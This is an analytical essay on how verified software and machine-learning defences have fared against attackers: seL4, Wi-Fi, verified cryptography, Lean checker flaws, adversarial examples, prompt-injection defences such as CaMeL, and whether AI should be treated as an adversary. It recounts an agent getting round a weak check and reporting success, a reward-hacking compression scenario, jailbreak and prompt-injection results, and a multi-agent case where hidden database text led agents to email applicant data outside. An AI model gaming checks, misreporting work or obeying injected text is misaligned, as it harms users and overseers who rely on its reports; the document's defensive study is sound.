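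The US defence research agency DARPA arranged a more hostile test than Csmith in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which gave professional penetration testers the design documents, source code and finished programs. In 2013 the testers broke into the original software of the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed or diverted it. Engineers then rebuilt the software on seL4, which kept the software's components separate. In a later flight, with a safety pilot on board, attackers took over some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

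HACMS also rebuilt a small drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how testers got into an ordinary quadcopter through its video camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link and flew it back to their own base. In August 2021 DARPA took the rebuilt version to DEF CON, a large hacking conference, and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's creators, announced that the attackers had failed completely.

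The trials in which attackers had full access to the source code are better evidence than the conference, which lasted only a few days and offered attackers little to gain. Most of the aircraft's software was unverified, and attackers did take over parts of it, but the verified kernel stopped them from going further. This result is useful to anyone who can't verify everything, but it depends on how the engineers divide the system. If the camera software had needed permission to steer the aircraft, seL4 would correctly have let it steer even after it was hijacked.

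### Where verified systems failed

A distributed system is a program that runs on several machines, which must stay in agreement even if some of them crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash a server or return wrong results.

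Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, thought that this total could mislead readers and quoted more of the paper. The bugs lay in three places:

- the specification, where a valid proof can still permit a wrong result;
- the shim layer, unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk;
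- the auxiliary tools that the developers used alongside the verified code.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the machines reach agreement, and found none. The proofs had worked, but a fault in the shim could still crash a user's server.

Wi-Fi encryption failed in a different way. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. In 2005 researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms that both sides know the network's password. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on the handshake that worked even though both proven properties still held.

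The phone encrypts each packet with a stream of bits that it computes from the key and a counter, and the counter must never repeat under the same key. If the phone's last reply gets lost, the access point sends its previous message again. Many devices responded by installing the same key a second time, which set the counter back to its starting value. An attacker could make this happen by blocking the reply. Suppose the phone then encrypts two messages m₁ and m₂ with the same stream k, where ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying. The stream cancels out:

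(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

If the attacker can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a standard request, he can work out m₂ without learning the key. The 2005 model covered how the two sides agree on a key, but not when a device should install it. Other researchers later built a model that included installation, counters and repeated messages, and proved that the repaired protocol resists attacks of this kind.

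### Spectre, Meltdown and a proof about time

Spectre and Meltdown, the timing attacks described earlier, exploited an assumption that nearly every proof about software had made. On many processors, Meltdown let an ordinary program make the processor fetch data belonging to the kernel. The processor detected that the program lacked permission and discarded the result, but the fetch had already left a trace in the cache. A model based on the processor's manual would not include that trace, because the manual describes results but not speed.

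seL4's proofs remained valid. The attacks read data and don't change it, so they had no bearing on the theorem about unauthorised changes, and the theorem about secrets had never covered timing. Its users still had a leak to deal with, and the seL4 researchers have been trying to close it since before Spectre had a name.

Their solution is called time protection. Sison explains that one program can send signals to another through hardware they share. If the first program fills the cache, the second runs more slowly, and it can read ones and zeros from its own speed. To prevent this, the operating system must give each program its own portion of the shared hardware or clear the hardware before switching programs. Clearing may take longer if the first program was busy, so the system must also wait until a fixed time before starting the second. If a switch takes between 20 and 50 microseconds,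 for example, the second program should always start 50 microseconds after the switch begins.

The researchers found that the method works where the hardware supports it, but modern processors lack some features it needs. On some x86 and ARM chips, no operating system could close every channel. The researchers have since worked with engineers at ETH Zürich on an open processor with an instruction that clears all the hidden state in a core and then waits until a set time.

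The proof that seL4 uses these features correctly is unfinished. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, June 2026) describes the remaining obstacles. If the proof succeeds, it will rule out every leak through the hardware state it covers, including leaks that nobody has discovered. It will apply only to machines with the new features, which people would have to buy.

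### A dispute about verified cryptography

Cryptographic code suits verification because it is short and has a mathematical definition. HACL\*, a verified library whose code Firefox and Linux use, has been in service since 2017. Bhargavan, who helped develop the library, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that 245,000 lines of verified source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. A further 1,800 lines of C are unverified and handle things such as differences between processors. In nine years the team twice found an error in a specification. Users found bugs in the unverified C more often than that, although it makes up only 1.3% of the output.

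Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, has since written another library, libcrux, and verified many of its core modules. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls the company CE Labs, describes thirteen flaws in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another let a 32-bit counter return to zero after about four billion messages, so the library reused values that must never repeat, much as the Wi-Fi devices had done.

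Kobeissi found the other four in the specifications and proofs. One concerned a step in ML-KEM, a recent encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers. The step multiplies a small number by 3,329, divides by a power of two and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, one adds half the divisor before dividing and then drops the fraction. If the divisor is 2, the number 0 should give

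(0 × 3,329 + 1) / 2 = ½, which becomes 0.

The specification instead added 1,664, which is right for the opposite step, where the divisor is 3,329. It therefore gave 832.

The program contained the correct formula, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the specification's mistake. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains that nobody had completed that proof, because the build settings made the prover accept the relevant module without checking it. A false lemma elsewhere stated that 12-bit values, which run from 0 to 4,095, always fit into a single bit. It went undetected because the prover skipped slow modules by default.

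Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's firm, which sells audits and was quarrelling publicly with Cryspen at the time. Bhargavan wrote that every code change must pass verification again, and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software replied the same day that the library's automatic checks never ran the slow proofs. Anyone can confirm the rounding error by hand, without trusting either side. On the evidence so far, Bhargavan is right if "verified code" means programs with completed proofs, since the three errors that Symbolic Software published that day were in the specifications and proofs. But the project's documentation listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified, and a customer reading it would have had no reason to doubt that.

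### AI tools on both sides

People now use AI both to write verified programs and to attack them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on hearing that the code was correct. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, on more than 105 million inputs.

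The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two flaws elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that opens archives had no theorems, and it crashed when a file gave a falsely enormous size for its data. The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on. The runtime adds a little to the amount of memory a program requests, and if the request is large enough, the total exceeds the largest number the machine can hold and wraps around to near zero. The runtime then reserves only a few bytes, so data that needs more space can overflow the buffer. The proof about lean-zip did not rule this out, because it assumed that the runtime was correct.

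*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote security software and a prover confirmed 49,280 separate claims about it. Some defects still got through. One encoder was correct for only one of the standard's settings, and another component had parts of a key derivation in the wrong order. In such cases the proofs were valid, but nobody had specified the property that mattered. In another case, an agent got round a weak check and reported success. The paper attributes the software's reliability to proofs combined with other checks.

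### Attacks on the proof checker

The seL4 developers think a mistake in their proof checker is very unlikely, and advise anyone worried about the proof to focus on its other assumptions. This is sensible advice if the people writing the proof are honest, because they could prove a false theorem through a flaw in the checker only if they hit the flaw by accident, exactly where the theorem was false.

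In July 2026 Lean's developers repaired two flaws in its kernel, the core program that checks proofs. Either flaw would have let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem. Lean (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That flaw could be exploited only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the checker, where it would have had easier ways to cheat. Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors, was not affected.

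Six days later, the developers repaired a flaw that did get past comparator. According to Lean, Ramana Kumar had discovered that the kernel failed to check certain parts of a definition. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* discusses a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, that exploited the flaw. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Ordinary users could not have triggered the flaw by mistake, because the part of Lean that reads their files catches the error first. To trigger it, somebody had to send the definition directly to the kernel.

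One precaution is to check every proof with a second, independently written program. The main alternative checker, nanoda, did not share this flaw but had another, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore protects better against honest mistakes than against an author who knows a flaw in each checker.

Errors outside the kernel can also produce false theorems. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting an implausibly short proof because of a flaw in a library function for handling text. The security firm found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Many verifiers also rely on automatic programs called solvers. A verifier typically uses a solver to search for a counterexample and treats the theorem as proved if the solver reports that none exists. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*,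 Philipp (2026) found errors in five solvers that could make them give this answer wrongly, and errors in three of the programs that check solvers' work.

One of the five was Z3, which the seL4 team uses in proving that the machine code matches the C. Such an error would make seL4's proof wrong only if Z3 had made it on one of that proof's own questions and it had hidden a real difference between the C and the machine code. Philipp's remedy is to make the solver supply evidence for each answer, and to accept the answer only if a verified checker confirms the evidence.

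These flaws matter much more for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, which depends on a checker that an untrusted AI can't fool. The 300-line checker mentioned earlier may be small enough to get right. But the flaws found in 2026 were in popular tools that experts had examined closely. Like makers of unverified software, Lean's developers have so far fixed flaws as they appear, though they have promised more testing and more independent checkers.

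### Breaking the proof or going round it

The table compares the cases in which somebody has proved something about a deployed or working system.

| System | What the proof covered | Flaws elsewhere | Violations of a proved property |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | C code, machine code, access rules | Small defects in start-up code and other assumptions; timing leaks | None reported |
| CompCert | Translation after the front end | Wrong code from the front end | None in six years of processor time |
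| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | The protocols | 16, in specifications, shim layers and tools | None in eight months |
| Wi-Fi handshake | Secrecy of the key, identity of both sides | Reinstallation of the key | None |
| HACL\* | Code against its specifications | Two wrong specifications, more bugs in unverified C | None reported |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | Some modules | Nine in unverified code, four in specifications and proofs | None shown |
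| lean-zip | Compression and decompression | Two | None found |

The last column is less impressive than it looks, because nobody can violate a property if its proof is valid and the proof's assumptions hold, so any flaw has to appear in the column before it. The cases do show that the proofs were generally valid, and that attackers and testers succeeded by exploiting what the proofs did not cover. How much a proof helps therefore depends on how much it leaves out. The seL4 proof leaves out the hardware and a couple of thousand lines of code. In hpke-rs, a flaw in the unverified part let messages repeat a value that must never repeat.

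The amount of work involved has limited what people verify. At seL4's rate, one person-year produces about 300 verified lines. Verifying Linux, which has more than 40 million lines, would take over 130,000 person-years at that rate, and probably more because nobody designed Linux to be verifiable. AI has already reduced the work needed for small projects such as lean-zip. The defects that remained in them suggest that more of the effort will go into specifications and the code around the verified part.

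People have sometimes closed a gap for good after finding it. The seL4 team used to assume that the compiler was correct, but on some processors it now proves that the compiler's output is correct. The later Wi-Fi model covers key reinstallation in general. Timing leaks have taken much longer to close because the fix requires new hardware.

These cases are weak evidence of what a strong attacker could do. Verified systems are few, and most are small because large ones cost too much to verify. Criminals usually have an easier target on the same machine, and intelligence agencies don't publish their results. Unverified systems do provide a benchmark. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that an AI system examined the 7% of Linux that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. For about $1.2 million, it found 948 separate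 flaws that would let such a user take full control. That is roughly one per 3,000 lines examined, which happens to match the old rule of thumb for serious bugs in commercial code.

At that rate, 10,000 lines would contain three or four such flaws on average, and the chance of their containing none would be about 3% (e^−3.4). seL4's record is therefore unlikely to be luck, if people have searched it as hard as the AI searched Linux. Nobody appears to have published a similar AI search of seL4. It would be most informative to search the start-up code, the device drivers and the hardware, where the proof gives no protection.

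## How machine-learning defences have fared against adaptive attackers

Kernels and compilers can be proved correct because people can specify what they should do. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a cat from pixels, so engineers adjust a neural network's settings until its answers match the labels on a large collection of pictures. How the network handles any other picture depends on what the training happened to produce. People who defend such models disagree about how far the lessons of ordinary software apply.

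The best-studied flaw in learned models is their vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model give a wrong answer. Two research groups independently described the problem in 2013 and 2014. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on defences, that such alterations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Ordinary tests therefore miss them, just as records of damaged cards would have missed the fraud against the British bank.

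### Defences for image classifiers

Researchers soon proposed many defences, which they at first tested mostly against existing attacks. A stricter test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs an attack to defeat it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied that test to nine defences accepted by a leading conference that year. Their designers claimed that all nine worked even against an attacker with a full copy of the network. Seven turned out to rely on the same effect, obfuscated gradients.

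An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter would bring the network closer to a mistake. Together, these calculations give the gradient, which the attacker follows by adjusting the image in small steps until the network gets it wrong. The seven defences made the gradient useless, which stopped the usual attacks but left the mistakes in place.

Suppose a model measures a picture's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, rounds it to the nearest tenth, and answers "cat" if the result is below 0.45. At a brightness of 0.44, a tiny change doesn't affect the rounded value, so the slope is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the brightness. But raising the brightness to 0.46 changes the answer, because the value then rounds up to 0.5.

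Athalye and colleagues found other ways to estimate the slopes. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Those six then classified between 0% and 9% of the attacked pictures correctly.

The other two defences used adversarial training, in which designers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. The better of the two still classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. An ordinary network gets about 95% of the unaltered pictures right.

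Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is too weak. For example, testers who may alter a picture as much as they like should always succeed, since they could replace it with a different picture. If they sometimes fail, their attack is flawed, and its other failures are poor evidence that the defence works.

The share of designers who tried adaptive attacks on their own defences rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined 13 recent defences, chosen to represent different ideas. They got round all 13 and found that most added no robustness.

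Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to attack the 13 defences. Many of the designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have beaten all 13, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a person has to tailor the attack to each defence. The designers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

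The study also showed that a new layer of defence can weaken an existing one, which the case for layered safeguards assumes won't happen. Several designers had combined their defence with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, although the designers had claimed that the two together were stronger than either alone.

### Defences for language models

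Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in text that the model reads while working for the user, such as a web page or an e-mail. Prompt injection matters most for agents, models that can use tools to send messages, move files or make payments.

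By 2025 many researchers were again testing their defences on fixed collections of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 well-known defences with attacks adapted to each one. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used several kinds of automatic search and ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

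| Type of defence | Number tested | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3 | Adds instructions that stress the user's task or tell the model to refuse harmful requests | Above 95% |
| Training on attacks | 3 | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | 4 | Uses a separate model to look for attacks | 71% for one, above 90% for the rest |
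| Hidden checks | 2 | Relies on a test whose details the attacker doesn't know | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. One model trained to resist prompt injection let through 2% of the attacks in a standard collection and 96% of the adapted ones. On a selected set of cases, automatic search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either.

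These rates don't measure how hard the defences are to break. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attack existed, not how much effort it took. They also tested different defences in different ways, so the rates can't be used to rank them. Keeping a defence secret helped somewhat. One of the hidden checks failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% against one who knew exactly how it worked. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers.

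Language models have improved since then, but not enough to stop determined attackers. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), attackers in a large public competition reported in March 2026 succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model tested.

### Why training on attacks sometimes works

This history resembles that of operating systems, whose owners patched one hole after another, but the problem is harder because a neural network has no faulty line of code to correct. Mozilla could describe exactly which route it closed when it stopped websites from altering the browser's shared objects. A developer who trains a model on a thousand attacks knows that the model now resists most of them, but can't describe with similar precision what else it will resist.

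Adversarial training of image classifiers is the main exception. Its designers search for new adversarial examples as the network changes, rather than using a fixed list, so each improvement faces a fresh attack. Brau and colleagues report that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47% in 2018 to 74%. Reaching 74% took 300 million computer-generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers who trained that network estimated that accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

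As with the repair of Firefox, the defender's search must be at least as good as the attacker's. This is feasible for images because simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people do. In 2025, people were still better than automatic methods at attacking language models, but even 500 inventive people couldn't produce the millions of fresh attacks that training needs. Better automatic attackers might help developers train more robust models, although they would help attackers too.

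Even the 74% is only an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because someone may find a better attack. *LiST* (2026) explains that a proof gives a lower limit. If a network still classifies 60% of pictures correctly under known attacks, and a proof covers 45% of all the pictures, its true robustness is between 45% and 60%.

### Certified robustness

Nobody can write a specification for "recognises cats", but one can specify that a model's answer must not change when somebody alters the picture by less than a set amount. A model has certified robustness for a given picture if there is a proof that it meets this specification. The proof covers every alteration within the limit, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. Brau and colleagues point out that a model may be certified for a picture even when its answer is confidently wrong.

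Checking a network's robustness exactly takes too long unless the network is fairly small. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that works for networks of any size. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Suppose there are only two labels, "cat" and "dog". Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the picture, and let p be a lower bound on the probability that the network calls a noisy copy a cat. If p is above one half, the vote provably stays "cat" for every alteration smaller than

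R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, the guarantee therefore extends to

R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

The proof considers the worst network that could have produced the same votes:

1. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and the network calls at least 99% of the cloud a cat.
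2. An attacker who alters the picture by an amount *d* moves the whole cloud by *d*/σ standard deviations.
3. He gains most if all the "dog" answers lie together in the direction he moves, beyond a flat boundary. The boundary starts 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and his alteration brings it *d*/σ closer.
4. The probability of "cat" is then still at least Φ(2.33 − *d*/σ), where Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity stays below a given number of standard deviations.

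An alteration of size 1 moves the cloud by 2 standard deviations. That leaves the boundary 0.33 standard deviations from the centre, so at least 63% of the votes are still for "cat". The majority is no longer certain when the alteration reaches size 1.16, because the boundary is then at the centre. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the network, because for any larger alteration there is some network with the same probabilities whose answer would change.

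Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender must estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If the network labels all 1,000 copies "cat", she can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. To guarantee twice the original radius at the same noise level, she would need about four million copies, all labelled "cat". She could add more noise instead, but that makes the pictures harder to recognise.

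Cohen and colleagues tried the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. For alterations of up to 0.5, their best network gave certified correct answers for 49% of pictures and classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly. For alterations of up to 3, the best network's figures were 12% and 44%.

### What counts as a small change

These distances are the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the picture's colour values, with each value written as a number between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, on this measure, an alteration of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

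An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colours for each, contains about 150,000 numbers. If somebody makes every one of them a single step brighter, the size of the change is

√150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52.

Nobody would notice this change, but it falls outside the guaranteed radius of 1.16. The proof therefore doesn't cover it, although the network would probably still give the right answer. Moving the camera slightly or putting a sticker on a road sign usually changes the pixel values far more.

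The theorem holds against any attacker, however clever, who keeps the size of his alteration below R, where size is the square root of a sum of squares. A real attacker cares only whether his alteration works and goes unnoticed, and neither corresponds closely to its size by this measure. The theorem's assumptions therefore again differ from real attacks, this time in how they measure an alteration.

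Measuring change is even harder for language, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording may preserve it. Brau and colleagues mention a certificate for text based on the number of edits a model can tolerate. It might help against misspellings meant to fool a spam filter, but a prompt injection can add whole paragraphs.

### Certified results by 2026

Much recent work builds the guarantee into the network, so that it needs to run only once for each picture. The designers limit how fast its scores can change. If altering a picture by *d* can never change the list of scores by more than *L* × *d*, the network has a Lipschitz constant of *L*. Its answer is then certain to stay the same for alterations up to

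(highest score − second-highest score) / (*L*√2).

If "cat" scores 3.0, "dog" scores 2.5 and *L* is 1, the guaranteed distance is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Without a known limit, even a big lead offers no protection. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's top score led by 10.2 on one picture, but an alteration of about 0.07 removed the lead. A network with a limit had a guaranteed distance of about 0.24 for the same picture.

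Progress has been slow, and accuracy drops quickly on harder collections. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares earlier networks at a distance of 108/255, or about 0.42. One classified 71.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and had certified correct answers for 49.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more labels, another scored 41.2% and 12.1%. *LipNeXt* reports better results than these on nearly every measure, using networks some of which have a billion or more parameters. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with certificates as large as those for the older image networks.

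The programs that issue certificates can also contain mistakes. When researchers formally verified one such program in Dafny, they found exploitable flaws in the widely cited original version. In one demonstration, the original certified a network as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, but attacks within the stated distance succeeded on more than the remaining 1.58%. Some programs also estimate *L* by a method that approaches the true value from below. If they stop too soon, the estimate is too low, and dividing by it gives a certified distance that is too large.

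### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Prompt injection works because a language model processes its user's request and a stranger's e-mail as one stream of text. The attacker's data ends up acting as instructions, as in a buffer overflow, so some researchers have looked for a way to keep instructions and data apart in agents.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed one in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Five of them also worked on the study that broke the 12 language-model defences. They called their system CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It does not try to make the model recognise attacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice in her inbox:

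1. A planning model sees her request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes one payment.
2. A second model reads the invoice and returns the amount and the account number. It has no access to tools.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It records where each value came from, and can check a security policy before every action.

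If the invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's e-mails to a stranger, the text cannot add that step to the plan, because the planning model never sees it. The attacker could still change the data the plan uses, for example by putting his own account number on the invoice. To stop that, the owner needs a policy, such as one that permits payments only to accounts she has approved. CaMeL can enforce such a default-deny rule because the interpreter checks each action.

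### What the separation costs

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, which has 97 everyday tasks and 35 attackers' goals. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks under its strict policies. The figure is for the models available at the time, and Tallam and Miller work for a security company that was proposing its own extensions to CaMeL.

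Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. When every agent used CaMeL, without any extra policies, the rate fell to 0.2%. *AutoDojo* (2026) also reports that few attacks on CaMeL succeed, but that the defence reduces usefulness.

The averages hide large differences between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. This benchmark therefore gives the owner of a GPT-5.5 agent no reason to use CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks were not the strongest adaptive ones. Earlier defences had also let almost no attacks through until somebody designed attacks for them. The stronger reason to use CaMeL is that its separation doesn't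 depend on the planning model recognising an attack.

CaMeL's main drawback is that the planning model must plan its actions before seeing any data. If an invoice refers to a price list in another e-mail, an ordinary agent can look for it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for that. On a separate industrial maintenance benchmark, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better planning seems to recover part of it.

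CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple prompts and filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the model has to write long programs. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of calls, and add that a large organisation may have to maintain policies for hundreds of tools.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't address jailbreaks and offers little protection if somebody tricks the user into pasting in a malicious request. It also doesn't check whether the agent's statements to the user are true. A misleading document can still produce a misleading summary, and the user may act on it.

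Untrusted text can also influence which part of an existing plan runs. If the plan says to pay overdue invoices immediately and schedule the rest, an attacker can get paid sooner by writing "overdue" on his invoice. Secrets may leak in similar ways. If a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can see the website's log can count the visits to learn the number.

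Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious gap when agents work together. They set up three CaMeL agents, one to read a database, one to send messages and one to direct the other two. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The directing agent copied the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to the outside address.

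All three agents had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every such team has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy is to pass data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. With this change, none of the benchmark attacks succeeded, but the share of maintenance tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

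The separation also depends on the interpreter, which nobody appears to have formally verified. Other researchers have shown that it sometimes loses track of where a value came from. For example, if a plan sets a variable to "yes" only when an e-mail contains a certain word, the value depends on the e-mail, but the interpreter may still label it as trusted. Tallam and Miller recommend rewriting plans in a simpler language and proving that the interpreter enforces its rules. That should be much easier than proving anything about the language models, because the interpreter is ordinary software with written rules.

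### Comparing the three approaches

| | Training on examples | Certified robustness | Architecture (CaMeL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None; tests show only which attacks failed | The answer stays the same for every alteration up to a stated size | Untrusted text cannot add actions to an agent's plan |
| Attackers covered | Those who use attacks like the ones in training | Anyone who keeps the alteration within that size | Anyone who controls what the agent reads, but not the user's request |
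| Main costs | Training, and sometimes refusals of honest requests | Lower accuracy, or many runs for each answer | Fewer completed tasks, slower work and policies to maintain |
| Main gaps | New attacks | Other kinds of change; stable wrong answers | False data, leaks and hand-overs between agents |

The best defence depends on whether the owner can state exactly what she wants to prevent. She can specify which accounts an agent may pay and enforce that rule with ordinary software, without trusting the model to obey it. She has no exact definition of a misleading summary, so to prevent those she still depends on training and on people who check the results. Certified robustness is useful in between, where small disturbances are a real danger and she can measure them, as she might with a sensor's signal.

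CaMeL also relies on the planning model to write the program the user asked for. It keeps outsiders from influencing that model, but if the model itself were working against the user, it could put a harmful action in the plan from the start. The interpreter would then carry out that action unless a policy forbade it.

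## Whether an AI system should be treated as an adversary

CaMeL keeps outsiders from influencing an agent's plan, but it trusts the model that writes the plan. Whether that is wise depends on what the model might try. The argument against listing known attacks applies when the attacker is a hostile optimiser, which searches for attacks missing from the list. A burglar or an intelligence service fits that description, but it is less clear that an AI system does when the defence is its own sandbox, its own rules or the test that scores its work.

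### Planning for the flaw to be found

Yudkowsky made the case for caution in *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website he helped to create. It advises designers to presume that every safety scheme is broken, including their own next one, until it has survived a sustained attack. In its example, a builder protects a password-checking program with a fortress, a room with twelve locks, and a proof that the program only ever answers "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer points out that the program compares the password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right.

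An attacker who measures how long each answer takes can work out the password one letter at a time. The builder had strengthened everything he thought of, but he had not thought of timing.

A system can strain a design in the same way even if nobody intended it to be hostile. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an agent rewarded for getting better at compressing its observations would do science and create art. Yudkowsky replied that it could score far more by building a device that encrypts a long string of zeros and then reveals the key. A billion encrypted bits look random and take about a billion bits to store until the device reveals the key, after which a few hundred bits are enough. To predict that the agent will do science is to claim that no other available action earns more reward, which is as hard to establish as the claim that no burglar can get in.

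Yudkowsky distinguishes security against a little brother, against a major government and against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. He thinks people can't achieve security against a superintelligence, and that if they did, it would be very hard for them to know they had.

### Not building the adversary

Yudkowsky's *Non-adversarial principle*, published on Arbital, holds that designers should design an advanced AI so that it never comes into conflict with the people who run it, rather than build stronger defences against it. If the AI has an off-switch, they should first ask how to build an AI that accepts the switch, and only then how to guard the switch. They should not run a program that searches for a way onto the Internet, even if they have cut every connection and expect the search to fail. Their own design determines what the program does, and they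 have no reason to want that search.

One test is whether the AI would do harm if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, Yudkowsky counts that as a bug, however unlikely the situation. He compares it with a space probe whose software would crash if all the planets lined up. NASA would fix the software even if it never expected that to happen.

It may seem inconsistent to expect an attack from the AI and also to insist that the AI should never attack. But the first idea is a way of examining a design, and the second describes which designs to look for. Let *s* be the chance that an AI searches for a way to do harm, and *f* the chance that such a search gets past the safeguards. The chance of harm is then

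*s* × *f*.

With invented figures of 10% for *s* and 1% for *f*, the chance is 1 in 1,000. If a more capable successor has the same *s* but gets past the safeguards half the time, the chance rises to 1 in 20. Somebody who expects *f* to approach 1 as AI improves can keep the risk low only by making *s* small, so the second idea follows from the first.

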